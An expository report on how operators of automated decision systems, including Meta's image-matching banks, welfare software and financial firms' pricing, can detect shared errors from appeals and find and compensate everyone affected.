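The software may delete a matching post or cover it with a warning screen. Meta also keeps banks of harmless images that the software should ignore. The software compares some banks only with new posts, and others with posts already on the platform.

An image bank can extend a correct decision to people who never complained. *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, 2024) describes a case in which a user reported an AI-generated image of an Indian woman as pornography. Meta automatically closed the report and an appeal. After the Oversight Board selected the case, Meta removed the post and added the image to a bank so that its software would remove other copies.

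A wrong entry spreads in the same way, and the system keeps removing copies of the image until someone deletes the entry. Outsiders know little about what the banks contain. The digital rights group CDT (2022) told the Board it could not tell whether Meta's bank included hashes from a database that several companies share. If the bank did include them, Meta could also remove posts because of another company's mistake.

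### The cartoon about the Colombian police

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the national police crest but showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later. By then, it had been viewed three times and nobody had reported it.

The image had matched an entry in a bank for criminal organisations. Meta told the Board that a reviewer had added the entry by mistake. Two reviewers are supposed to agree on each addition to this kind of bank, so if the check worked as Meta described, two people made the same mistake. The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, the one against inciting violence. Meta later accepted that both decisions were wrong.

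The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) reports that 210 of the 215 people who appealed the removal of other copies won (98%), but Meta left the image in the bank. Meta took the image out and reversed all the remaining removals only after the Board selected the case. It also cancelled the resulting strikes (marks against a user's account) and restored any features it had restricted.

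Meta could evidently find the affected posts, which was much harder for the Dutch government in the childcare benefits scandal. The removals and successful appeals had triggered an alert to Meta's engineers at about the time it removed the user's comment, but a month later nobody had reviewed the entry. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the teams responsible for judging content.

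Like the people who won Robodebt appeals, the 210 users who won had no reason to take their cases further. The user who appealed to the Board was presumably one of the five who lost. If Meta's reviewers had decided all 215 appeals correctly, the Board might never have heard about the cartoon.

Meta's *Restored content*, last updated less than three weeks after the Board's decision, describes a better practice, in which one person's appeal is enough for Meta to restore all the posts of the same content that it wrongly removed. In the cartoon's case, 210 successful appeals had not led Meta to restore every post.

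Meta would not let the Board publish the total number of removals, arguing that the figure did not accurately reflect the quality of the banks. The Board called the number significant even for a company of Meta's size. There were about 21,500 removals if 1% of the people affected appealed, or about 2,150 if 10% did.

### Using appeals to suspend an entry

The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its recommendations do not. It made three in this case:

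- Meta should re-examine banked content that attracts many appeals with a high success rate, and tell the Board what rates trigger a review.
- It should limit the time between flagging an entry for review and removing it from the bank if it proves harmless.
- It should publish the rate of mistaken entries for each content policy.

Under the Board's recommendation, a high appeal success rate would trigger a review of the entry rather than automatic deletion, and staff would then decide whether to remove it.

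In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, Meta accepts the first recommendation in part. Some teams were adopting an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement against a group of matching posts once a small number of appeals succeed and the ratio of successful to failed appeals is high enough. Staff then review the entry and can move a harmless image to an "ignore" bank. For some established banks, staff already identified entries with a high rate of appeal within 48 hours. Meta also agreed to work on time limits, but said these would differ between banks because separate teams run the banks for different purposes.

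A circuit breaker needs to use both the number of appeals and their success rate. According to Meta's *Appealed content*, appeals can rise simply because Meta has removed more posts, for instance after a spam attack. A high success rate also means little after only two appeals.

Suppose a bank pauses an entry after ten decided appeals if at least half have succeeded. Only five appeals over the cartoon failed, so the bank would have paused its entry after the tenth decision, whatever order the decisions came in. A statistical test could provide a better threshold, but any trigger based on appeals will miss images that few people share. If 1% of users appeal, ten appeals correspond to about 1,000 removals, so an image with 300 copies would probably never reach the threshold. Meta would have to find such errors another way, for example by checking a random sample of entries.

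Pausing an entry also does not restore posts that Meta has already removed. When Meta checks existing posts against a bank, it may delete most of the copies before a reviewer decides the first appeal. The pause then prevents little harm, and Meta has to restore the posts.

Meta refused to publish error rates for the banks, arguing that they could mislead because a later stage of review may correct an earlier mistake. Appeals corrected 210 of the cartoon's removals but left in place the bank entry that had caused them. That is a good reason to publish the rate of mistaken entries as well as the accuracy of final decisions.

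### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Meta had responded to 326 of the Oversight Board's recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). Meta marks the recommendation on time limits as complete in an appendix to that report, although it still describes its commitment as partial. When an entry produces a high volume of matches, the system now pauses enforcement so that staff can review the entry. If staff miss their target time, enforcement stops permanently.

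Under the new rule, the removals would stop if nobody reviewed an alert, whereas in 2022 the cartoon stayed in the bank. But a harmful image could also stay up because reviewers were too busy, most likely during an attack or a war, when many people share such images at once. Meta's description includes no exception for the most dangerous material.

The new trigger depends on the number of matches, whereas the Board proposed one based on successful appeals. Popular images are likely to set it off whether or not they break a rule, while an image banked by mistake may not if few copies are posted. Meta describes what seems to be the same system in *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025). It says the system detects banked images that match harmless posts, but does not explain how the system recognises those posts as harmless.

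Meta gave the Board its guidance in confidence and has not published the target time, so outsiders cannot check how quickly staff review entries. The Board had asked Meta to measure how long it took to restore harmless posts. Meta said in its update that staff remove a harmless image from the bank, but it did not mention restoring posts that the software deleted before the pause.

Meta now publishes overall accuracy figures. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts enforcement precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which implies that about 9% of Meta's actions on Facebook are mistaken. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) uses a more flattering measure, the share of all posted content that Meta wrongly removed, which was less than 0.1% in a quarter. People post hundreds of billions of items in a quarter, and 0.1% of just 100 billion would be 100 million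 wrong removals.

Neither figure would reveal a faulty bank entry. If one entry wrongly removed 10,000 posts in a period when Meta took 10 million actions, overall precision would fall by only 0.1 percentage points.

Other software faults have continued to affect many posts at once. Meta reported that a bug briefly more than doubled its wrong removals in late 2025, but did not say whether it had restored the posts. In October 2026 the Board criticised Meta for removing content linked to the "No Kings" protests against Donald Trump and to Brazil's election. Meta blamed technical glitches, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026). It is unclear whether a matching bank played a part in either incident.

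### Identical content with parallel context

The Board's charter requires Meta to assess whether it is feasible to apply a ruling to other users' "identical content with parallel context". This is weaker than a duty to apply the ruling, because Meta can conclude that doing so is not feasible.

Meta says it first uses the Board's decision to define what counts as identical, such as another post with the same image, and then defines a parallel context, such as a post that expresses the same sentiment about the image. It says operations staff look into how to apply the decision consistently to matching posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

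Meta promises to apply the outcome of an appeal to copies in parallel contexts only when it is "technically and operationally possible". Its software may fail to recognise a copy that differs slightly from the original. The promise has no stated deadline. Meta also decides which contexts count as parallel, and a narrow definition would exclude people with much the same complaint.

Meta does not say how many posts it has restored under this rule. It publishes the total number of posts it restores each quarter, including those whose owners did not appeal, but that total also includes posts that were correctly removed, such as those with a link that was malicious at the time and later became safe. In the cartoon case, Meta had already restored the other copies when the Board issued its decision, and said it needed to take no further action. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many people who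 never appealed have benefited from someone else's case.

### When copies of an image need different decisions

Robodebt's averaging was unlawful for every debtor, but images are harder to deal with because one copy may break Meta's rules while another does not. Meta allows posts that clearly condemn, neutrally discuss or report on a dangerous organisation, but not posts that glorify it. A photograph of an armed group's leader could therefore be allowed in a news report but not in a recruitment post, because the surrounding text differs even though the image's hash is the same.

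The Oversight Board (2024) warned in a paper that automated moderation systems struggle to understand context and so apply rules wrongly. In a more recent Board case, *Graphic Videos From Iran*, Meta removed videos that two users had posted to raise awareness. Someone else could share the same footage to celebrate the violence.

In June 2025, the Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* examined two posts containing the Odal rune, an old letter that the Nazis adopted. One combined the rune with the slogan "Defend Europe" and a photograph of a woman wearing a swastika on an iron cross. The other showed drawings of the rune with a neutral account of its early history, and offered prints for sale. The Board agreed with Meta that the first should come down and the second should stay up. Its members disagreed about a third post, which paired a different symbol with a message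 of Slavic pride. Software is unlikely to sort thousands of copies reliably if people who have studied a post closely can disagree about its context.

Meta generally removes most of the symbols on its list unless the context clearly permits them. For a few symbols with common harmless uses, including the Odal rune, it relies on specialist staff to judge the context.

An appeal can therefore succeed for two different reasons. The image may never have belonged in the bank, as with the cartoon. It is then sensible to restore every copy, even if a few have captions that break another rule. Or the image may belong in the bank, but the person who appealed was condemning it. Restoring every copy would then bring back propaganda along with news reports, so someone needs to review the posts individually.

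These cases can have the same success rate. Suppose Meta removes 1,000 copies of an extremist image, 600 from posts that condemn it and 400 from posts that praise it. People who condemned it are probably more likely to appeal. If 54 people who condemned it and six who praised it appeal, and reviewers decide every case correctly, 90% of the appeals succeed. But 40% of all the removals were correct, and deleting the entry would let people post the image with praise again.

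For an image like this, Meta could change the bank's action from deletion to a warning screen, or send matches to human reviewers. To choose a remedy, it would need reviewers to record whether they upheld an appeal because of the image or the words around it.

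## Detecting a shared error and finding everyone it affected

Meta had 210 successful appeals about a single image, so it knew where to look for the error. Most operators start with a collection of upheld appeals and have to work out whether a shared error caused them. They then have to find the people affected by the same error who never appealed. Appeals can help a lot with detecting the error, but finding those people depends mainly on which records the operator kept.

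### Comparing reports with the population

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to spot a pattern while reports are still arriving. It compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the reference population, meaning everyone the system made decisions about. The paper groups people by age, sex and race, but a group can be any set of cases that the operator can identify in its data. An operator looking for a shared error could also group cases by software version or source of income data.

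For each group *G*, the test chooses between two hypotheses:

- no alarm: *μ* < *β* × *μ*₀
- alarm: *μ* > *β* × *μ*₀

Here *μ* is the group's share of reports, *μ*₀ is its share of the reference population, and *β* is the degree of over-representation the operator will tolerate. With *β* = 2, a group that makes up 10% of the population triggers an alarm only if it accounts for more than 20% of reports.

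An ordinary significance test assumes that someone looks at the data once. An operator who checks after every report, and for many groups, has many more chances to mistake luck for a pattern. Dai and colleagues offer two kinds of test that allow for this. One keeps a running count for each group and raises an alarm when the count exceeds the expected number by a wide enough margin. The other works like a series of bets against the no-alarm hypothesis. It starts with a stake of 1 for each group, and every report multiplies the stake by

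1 + *λ*(*x* − *βμ*₀)

where *x* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't. The size of the bet, *λ*, lies between 0 and 1, and the algorithm adjusts it as reports come in. If the group is not over-represented, the stake should not grow on average, so it will rarely become large. The alarm threshold is the number of groups divided by the accepted risk of a false alarm. With 20 groups and a 10% risk, the stake has to reach 200.

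### An example with 100 upheld appeals

Suppose an operator has upheld 100 appeals, and 30 of them came from a group that received 10% of its decisions. If members of the group were no more likely than others to receive a wrong decision or to appeal it, we would expect about 10. With *λ* fixed at 0.5 for simplicity, each appeal from the group multiplies the stake by 1.45, and each of the others multiplies it by 0.95. After 100 appeals the stake is about 1,900, far above 200.

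But members of this group may appeal more readily. If they are twice as likely as others to contest a wrong decision, their expected share is (0.1 × 2) ÷ (0.1 × 2 + 0.9), or 18%. If they are four times as likely, it is 31%.

| Group's readiness to appeal, compared with others | Expected among 100 upheld appeals | Stake after 30 appeals from the group and 70 from others |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 10 | About 1,900 |
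| Twice as high | 18 | About 37 |
| Four times as high | 31 | About 0.06 |

If people in this group are twice as ready to appeal, 30 appeals are still well above the expected 18. If the operator were watching only this group, the threshold would be 10, and a stake of 37 would raise the alarm. With 20 groups, the operator would need about 150 appeals in the same proportions. If people in this group are four times as ready to appeal, 30 appeals are no more than expected, and collecting more would not help.

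Unless members of the group are at least about 3.9 times as ready to appeal as everyone else, they must have received more than their share of wrong decisions.

Dai and colleagues make the same point using the ratio of reports to harmful decisions. If this ratio is at most *b* times as high in the group as in the whole population, and the group is over-represented among reports by a factor of *β*, then the group's risk of harm is at least *β*/*b* times the average. For example, if *β* is 1.75 and *b* is 1.25, the risk is at least 1.4 times the average. The operator cannot determine *b* from the reports alone, so it has to estimate *b* from other evidence or assume a value.

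### Results on vaccine and mortgage data

The researchers first applied their tests to US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, and used vaccination figures to estimate each group's share of the population. With *β* = 2, the betting test identified men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on 8 May. The researchers already knew that young men were at higher risk and that myocarditis was the side effect to examine, whereas someone running the database at the time would have had to choose it from many others.

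The mortgage data are closer to an automated decision system. They cover about 183,000 applications to three large US lenders in 2019, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. The researchers counted a decision as harmful if the lender refused someone whose debts were low relative to their income. No one had filed reports, so the researchers simulated three cases, in which every refused applicant reported, those in good financial health reported more often, or those in poor financial health reported more often.

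With *β* = 1.2, the betting test needed an average of 403 to 638 reports to identify its first group. That group's true risk of harm averaged 1.65 to 1.70 times that of the whole population, so the test was finding real disparities. Stricter settings required far more reports, with an average of more than 16,000 at *β* = 1.8 when financially healthy applicants reported most.

A faster version of the counting test did badly in one setting, where people in poor financial health reported most and *β* was 1.6. The first group it identified had an average risk only 1.05 times that of the population. The test had correctly found a group that reported a lot, but that group had suffered hardly any excess harm. Using upheld appeals instead of raw complaints should reduce this problem, because a reviewer has already rejected the weak complaints.

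### Who appeals

In practice, appeal rates differ meaningfully between groups. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) examined 3.7 million property tax valuations in Cook County, Illinois, where a machine learning model estimates what homes are worth. Owners appealed about 13% of the valuations to the assessor, and half of those who appealed got a lower value. The owner of a home valued at 2.7 times as much as another was 6.5 percentage points more likely to appeal. Among homes of similar value, appeals were less common in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents.

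The county had a history of overvaluing cheaper homes relative to expensive ones, so the owners with most reason to appeal were among the least likely to do it. A test based on appeals could easily have pointed to the wrong homes. Appellants in neighbourhoods with more minority residents won somewhat larger reductions, perhaps because they appealed only when the mistake was obvious. Liu could not check this, because the data do not show how much the county had overvalued the homes of people who did not appeal.

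Researchers can sometimes measure reporting habits directly. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) studied complaints to city services about problems such as fallen trees. The first complaint shows that a problem exists, and the rate of further complaints before an inspection shows how readily people nearby report it. Residents of some neighbourhoods reported similar problems three times as quickly as residents of others. In New York, reporting was faster in areas with higher incomes and more graduates.

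Operators cannot copy this method directly, because usually only one person can appeal against a given decision. They can instead check a random sample of decisions and see which of the people who received wrong decisions had appealed. They can also compare groups that should be about equally willing to appeal. People rarely know which software version decided their case, so a sudden excess of upheld appeals from one version is better evidence of a fault than an excess from a wealthy suburb, where people may be more willing to appeal.

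### Errors that affect everyone

Comparing groups does not work when an error affects all of them equally. HMRC's pension calculation overcharged taxpayers of every kind, so no group would have stood out. The total number of successful appeals can still help detect such an error.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, treats successful appeals as a minimum count of wrong decisions. If a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals on appeal, at least 47,000 were wrong by its own standards. That is 4.7%, so a platform that had set itself a limit of 3% has exceeded it. This holds no matter who appealed, because errors that nobody appealed could only raise the total.

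Some reversals may not be admissions of error, such as when a user supplies new evidence or a reviewer restores a post out of goodwill. In this example, the conclusion holds unless more than 36% of the reversals were of that kind. The platform also doesn't have to wait for every appeal, because it will have passed the 3% limit once about 64% of the eventual reversals have come in.

Agarwal and colleagues require the platform to match each reversal to the period in which it made the original decision, count each decision only once, and set its target beforehand. A low count of reversals does not prove that few decisions were wrong. The hypothetical operator in the first section, for example, reversed only 180 of its 20,000 wrong decisions.

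### Tracing a faulty rule or data source

Once the operator knows the cause, finding the people affected can be fairly simple. Suppose a benefits agency discovers that its software wrongly refused everyone with savings above £10,000. The agency can search for the faulty version's decisions about people with savings above that amount. If it finds 3,000 refusals, it can recalculate them without the savings limit, keeping everything else unchanged. Perhaps 2,400 people would have qualified, while the other 600 earned too much anyway.

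The search should start from the faulty condition rather than the wording of complaints, because claimants may describe the same fault in many ways and some will have complained about something else. The search should also cover people who gained from the error.

Even a well-designed search will miss some people. If an online eligibility checker used the same savings limit, it will have deterred some people from applying, so the agency has no decision about them to correct. A refusal may also have led to other decisions, such as a demand to repay an advance. To find those, the agency has to check other systems for decisions based on the refusal.

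Bad data make recalculation harder. If an employer's payroll file was wrong, the agency can find everyone whose benefit depended on it, but needs the correct earnings to work out what each person should have received. If the decision record does not show which file the software used, staff have to look for indirect signs, as staff did when they searched untagged Robodebt files for identical fortnightly earnings.

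### Rerunning past cases on a corrected model

A learned model derives its scoring from past examples, so there may be no single rule to search for. The operator can train a corrected model, run old cases through it and look for decisions that change.

Retraining changes some results even when nobody corrects anything. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) explains that models with similar overall accuracy can disagree about individuals, and that updates can change individual predictions. Suppose a corrected model approves 3,000 of a bank's 40,000 past refusals. The bank then retrains the old model without removing the fault, and this version approves 1,200 of the same refusals. The correction might therefore account for about 1,800 of the changes, but the totals do not show which ones.

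Training several versions of each model would help identify the people affected. The strongest candidates are those whom the corrected versions consistently approve and the uncorrected versions consistently refuse. In tests on chemistry data, *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) found that even one additional model was enough to rank predictions by how likely they were to change after retraining, and that this worked better than using the original model's own uncertainty.

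Freiesleben and colleagues would go further and treat disagreement between equally well-supported models as grounds for overturning a decision. This has some merit, because a person's refusal may depend on an arbitrary choice of model. But the bank would then have to reconsider many decisions that the original fault did not affect, so it is better to keep those decisions separate in a look-back from the ones it did affect.

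If the operator suspects a particular input, it can change that input while keeping the same model and compare the results, which avoids the effects of retraining. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a tool that does this for job applications. The tool can check all of a period's past decisions to see whether a rejected candidate would have advanced if information linked to a protected characteristic had not lowered the score. It then gives auditors a ranked list of suspect decisions to review. This method won't help if the fault comes from information the model never had.

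Rerunning the corrected model also misses people it still gets wrong. If an official made the decision and the model only provided a recommendation, a different recommendation would not necessarily have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* notes that an official may use a good prediction badly or make up for a poor one.

### Searching for similar cases

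An operator can instead start with a successful appeal and look for similar cases. This is quick and does not require a new model, but the results depend on what counts as similar. If an employer's payroll file was wrong, for example, the error affects its employees whatever they earn. A search based mainly on earnings would miss most of them and include many unaffected people who work elsewhere.

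Freiesleben and colleagues show why explanations of a model's decision are not enough to identify everyone affected by a shared error. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised an applicant's chance of approval. That suggests the model is wrong about some similar applications, but not which ones. Similar cases are therefore worth reviewing, but similarity alone is not a good reason to reverse the decisions.

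The appeal file often contains better clues than the original decision. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) examined 27 appeals in an e-commerce business, 19 of which succeeded. Reviewers carried out an average of 4.9 checks in the successful appeals and 2.0 in the others. The sample is small, but it suggests decisive evidence often emerges only during the appeal. If staff record each check and its result, the operator can search for other cases where the same check might change the outcome.

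A model trained on past appeals could also predict which other decisions would be overturned. The *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) uses the outcomes of past health insurance appeals to train such models, which are intended to help patients decide how to proceed and to inform regulators. An insurer could apply a similar model to denials that nobody appealed, but it might work worst for groups that seldom appeal, because it would have learned only from people who did.

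### Looking for groups with many errors

Researchers have also developed software that searches for error slices, which are groups for which a model is unusually inaccurate. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a group whose average error exceeds the whole population's by a set amount. The search needs cases whose correct answers are known. These cases should not come from the model's training data, which the model may fit almost perfectly. Appeals supply some correct answers, but only for people who appealed.

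A group with a high error rate still contains correct decisions. Suppose an operator finds a group of 5,000 people in which 40% of decisions are wrong, compared with 5% among the other 95,000. Reversing every decision in the group would fix 2,000 errors but overturn 3,000 correct decisions. It would also leave 4,750 errors elsewhere, although many of those may have other causes.

Software that tries thousands of combinations of characteristics will find a few groups with high error rates by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), a paper on failures of language models, therefore treats such groups as candidates rather than confirmed findings, even one with an error rate of 95%. An operator should check each group against new cases before acting on it.

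Operators also can't easily tell which search method to trust. *HiBug2* (2025) reports that the field has no standard way to evaluate these methods. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses two measures that would suit a look-back: how many of the cases ranked highest for a discovered group belong to the faulty group, and how much of the faulty group the search captures. Researchers can calculate both because they know which cases in their test data belong to the faulty group. An operator that doesn't yet know whom the error affected can only estimate the two measures from a sample.

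### Estimating the number of errors from a sample

None of these searches shows how many people it missed. To find out, the operator has to examine a random sample that includes people who did not appeal and cases that no search identified.

The sample does not have to be large if the error is common. If staff recheck 400 of 100,000 decisions and find 80 wrong, the best estimate is 20,000 wrong decisions, with a 95% margin of error of about 4,000. That is precise enough to plan a look-back and set a budget. Australia's income apportionment estimate grew more than fiftyfold after officials took a sample instead of counting open cases.

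Rare errors are much easier to miss. If a fault affects one decision in 1,000, there is a 67% chance that a sample of 400 will contain no examples. Even if the sample contains none, up to about 750 decisions in 100,000 could still be wrong. The operator can improve its chances of finding an error by sampling more heavily from suspect groups, as long as it adjusts the overall estimate accordingly.

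*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment checks in the US food assistance programme, shows the value of reviewing cases that software doesn't flag. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met their accuracy target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it by also carrying out ordinary reviews of other cases. Even when the AI flagged all of the errors it could detect, the figures were 21 and 27, because there were some types of error that only ordinary reviews could find.

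Agarwal and colleagues reject a shortcut that uses the overlap between an audit and the appeals to estimate how many errors both have missed. The method, similar to one biologists use to estimate animal populations, assumes that the audit and the appeals find errors independently. But obvious mistakes are more likely both to prompt an appeal and to attract an auditor's attention, so the overlap is too large and the estimated total number of errors is too low.

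### Which records to keep

All these methods depend on what the operator stored when it made the decision. At a minimum, it should keep:

- The inputs, with their sources. The operator should save the values that the software used, because another agency may later correct or delete its own copy.
- The version of the rules or model, including its settings. Without this, the operator cannot separate decisions made before and after a fault appeared.
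- The output, including any score and whether an official followed the recommendation.
- The reason for the decision, in a form that staff can search. If several conditions led to a refusal, the record should list all of them.
- The outcome of any appeal, linked to the original decision, with the cause of the error and any new evidence.

Landau and colleagues recommend that a system be able to reproduce any past decision, so that the same inputs give the same output when someone challenges the decision. This is straightforward for most rule-based software but may be impossible with a language model. In an example from *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), a model given the same request six times approved it three times. The operator of such a system can't reconstruct a lost decision by running the model again, so the operator has to save the original output and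 all of the model's inputs.

The same example shows why old records need correcting. The model rejected all six attempts when researchers gave it similar past cases marked as denied, and accepted all six when they changed the labels to approved. So if a system consults earlier decisions, an uncorrected error in them can affect decisions about new applicants long after the operator has fixed the original fault. A look-back should include those later decisions too.

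Records of causes are useful only if staff fill them in reliably. *AI Appeals Processor* (2026) found that staff at a public agency put letters from citizens in the correct category only 67% of the time. Most of the mistakes made by the software tested in the study involved categories that overlapped in law. The letters were not all appeals against decisions, but similar mistakes could occur with reason codes. Operators should have the decision system automatically record facts such as its version and data source, and leave staff to record only what requires judgment.

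### How operators use appeals in practice

There is little public evidence that operators routinely do any of this. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studied Avola, rule-based software that a Dutch municipality uses to advise staff on who qualifies for welfare benefits. The municipality passes a complaint to the official responsible for the case. In its own assessment of the system, the municipality stated that it did not track error rates and described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

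The researchers concluded that the municipality might be handling complaints one at a time, without combining them to reveal patterns. They did not establish that it was, and they found no evidence that the system had violated anyone's fundamental rights. The study had only eight participants. Still, without a count of errors, the municipality had no good basis for calling them marginal.

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no public system in mainstream use that collects individual reports about an AI system, combines them and acts on the results. Companies may do this privately, as Meta does when successful appeals trigger a pause for some of its image banks. The paper argues that whoever runs such a system should link particular findings to particular actions, so that finding a pattern doesn't just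 produce another report.

*Collective Recourse for Generative Urban Visualizations* (Mushkani, 2025), which concerns AI-generated pictures of city streets, proposes one way to decide when reports of a problem require action. It multiplies scores for the problem's severity, the number of people reporting it, how representative they are and the quality of their evidence, and the operator has to act if the result exceeds a threshold. In a simulation of 240 reports, one threshold caught 75% of the problems that needed action, and 93% of the cases it selected were genuine.

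Those figures come from invented data, and one part of the formula would work badly for shared errors. It gives less weight to reports from an unrepresentative group, to prevent a vocal minority from dominating. But if a faulty payroll file affects only one employer's staff, the people who complain will be unrepresentative because of the error itself. Under Dai and colleagues' 2025 test, the same imbalance would be a sign that something was wrong.

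Detecting a pattern also doesn't ensure that anyone corrects it. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) examine 43 cases in which people challenged AI systems, and list compensation for individuals separately from changes to the system. Success was often partial or reversible. They advise campaigners to keep up the pressure after an initial victory, because an institution can still delay or retreat at the separate stage of carrying out the promised change.

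## Legal duties to correct beyond the person who complained, and legal bars to doing so

An operator that finds an error affecting several people is not always legally required to correct it for those who never complained. Financial regulators come closest to requiring this. European law on AI and data protection mostly gives rights that each person must exercise individually. Rules on deadlines and final decisions can also prevent people from recovering losses from old errors.

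### UK rules for financial firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial firms in the UK. Its *DISP 1.3 Complaints handling rules* require firms to take reasonable steps to identify and remedy recurring or systemic problems when they handle complaints, for instance by looking for common causes and checking whether these affect other products. Under non-binding guidance in the same document, firms should also find out how much harm customers who have not complained may have suffered, and consider whether to contact them and offer redress.

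A newer set of binding rules, the Consumer Duty, partly makes up for this. If a firm finds that it has harmed retail customers, it must act in good faith and take appropriate action, which can include redress. FCA's *Good and Poor Practice on identifying and rectifying harm* (2026) gives examples of what the regulator considers appropriate. In one, a software change made an insurer miscalculate some premiums. The insurer first planned to include only customers affected since it noticed the fault, then traced the fault to its beginning and included everyone. The examples of poor practice are much like the gaps in the public-sector cases:

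- A firm had lost most of the cases that customers took to the ombudsman, but offered redress only to others with open complaints.
- A firm left out former customers without trying to contact them.
- A firm refused to pay anyone owed less than £250, without looking into those customers' circumstances.
- A firm planned to send one letter and exclude anyone who did not answer it.

The FCA prefers schemes that include customers unless they opt out, because many people never respond to letters. But it leaves firms a good deal of discretion. For example, it approves of an insurer that mispriced a product for one day, with almost no effect on what customers paid, and simply wrote to them inviting them to complain.

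Firms also need data that would reveal the problem. The law firm TLT reports that most firms the FCA looked at had a process for analysing root causes, but that some could not break down their complaints data by type of customer.

Sometimes the regulator finds the shared error itself. The FCA discovered that some motor insurers automatically deducted money from payouts on stolen or written-off cars, assuming the cars already had some damage. Careful owners lost most, whether staff or software applied the deduction. The FCA expects about 270,000 motorists to receive £200 million, and insurers have already paid £129 million to almost 150,000 of them. The FCA's deputy chief executive told customers that insurers will contact them and "there's nothing you need to do", according to Motor Finance Online.

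### Redress across a whole market

Section 404 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the FCA order every firm in a market to review its past business and compensate customers. The FCA can use this power only if there appears to have been a widespread or regular failure to follow the rules, and customers have suffered a loss for which a court could give them a remedy.

The FCA is using this power for car loans. Lenders had failed to give borrowers important information, including details of the commission lenders paid to car dealers, so some borrowers paid more than they needed to. Credit Connect's *FCA publishes redress scheme for the motor finance sector* (2026) puts the scheme's cost at £9.1 billion, with 12.1 million qualifying agreements. According to the FCA's *Motor finance consumer redress scheme* (2026), customers would receive £7.5 billion, most of them by the end of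 2027.

The scheme covers loans from as far back as April 2007, but the FCA has regulated consumer credit only since April 2014. Some firms argue that the FCA therefore cannot use section 404 for the earlier loans. The FCA replies that the lenders' conduct was unfair under an older law that does not depend on its rules. Grant Thornton's *FCA motor finance redress scheme* explains that the FCA split the scheme in two so that a challenge over the older loans need not delay redress for the newer ones.

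Four challengers went to the Upper Tribunal, which suspended parts of the scheme in July 2026 on terms the FCA had agreed with them. Lenders do not have to pay redress until the hearing ends on 3 March 2027 (Wraight, *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended*, 2026). While preparing its defence, the FCA found that it had misclassified some of the loans behind an interest-rate adjustment in its compensation formula (Business Quarter, *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors*, 2026). A formula that sets compensation for millions of agreements can contain a shared error too. Because of the delay, the mistake came to light before lenders had to pay.

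### Australia's guidance on consumer remediation

Australia's financial regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), expects more than the FCA does. ASIC's *Consumer remediation* (2022) applies to licensed financial firms and explicitly covers errors in pricing algorithms. A firm that may have caused a loss must start a remediation without waiting for complaints. The guide is based on firms' legal duty to provide services "efficiently, honestly and fairly", but it is not law.

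The look-back period goes back to the date when the firm reasonably suspects the error first caused a loss. Before 2022, firms could generally look back only seven years, according to the law firm Mallesons. Missing records can still limit the period, but the firm should first consider whether it can fill the gaps with assumptions that favour the customer.

In one of ASIC's examples, a bank promised some customers free financial advice but can't tell which of them it wrongly charged several years ago. A sample of the surviving files shows that 78% of customers did not get their discount. The bank refunds everyone whose file is missing. If the missing files resemble the sample, about 22% of these people get money they were not owed. ASIC accepts some overpayment because the bank saves the cost of reconstructing the files. But it is wary of paying everyone an average, since that underpays people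 with large losses.

Firms should include affected customers automatically and pay them in a way that requires no action from them, such as a bank transfer. They should not exclude someone for failing to answer a letter or to prove a loss. Current customers should get their money however small the sum. If a former customer is owed A$5 or less, the firm may give the money to charity instead, but may not keep it.

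The Australian government did not apply this standard to its own payments for income apportionment. People must apply for a payment, most have a year to do so, and recipients give up any legal claim over the practice. ASIC tells firms that they should generally not ask customers to sign settlements that waive their legal claims.

Firms do not always follow the guide either. A review reported by Money Management found that some firms required extra approval to look back beyond a certain number of years, which could wrongly shorten the review period.

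### A 25-cent fee and a forgotten report

New Zealand's TSB Bank made an error that hardly anyone would appeal. In November 2017 it rewrote the terms of its business cheque accounts to make the fees clearer. The new terms left out some kinds of transaction, but the bank's systems kept charging 25 cents for them until November 2023. News Wire's *TSB overcharged business accounts for six years, FMA warns* (2026) reports that the error affected 7,309 accounts and that the bank repaid NZ$1.73 million, including interest and compensation. That is about NZ$237 per account. Indian Weekender's *Bank refunds $1.73m after wrongly charging 7,300+ business customers* (2026) gives the same total.

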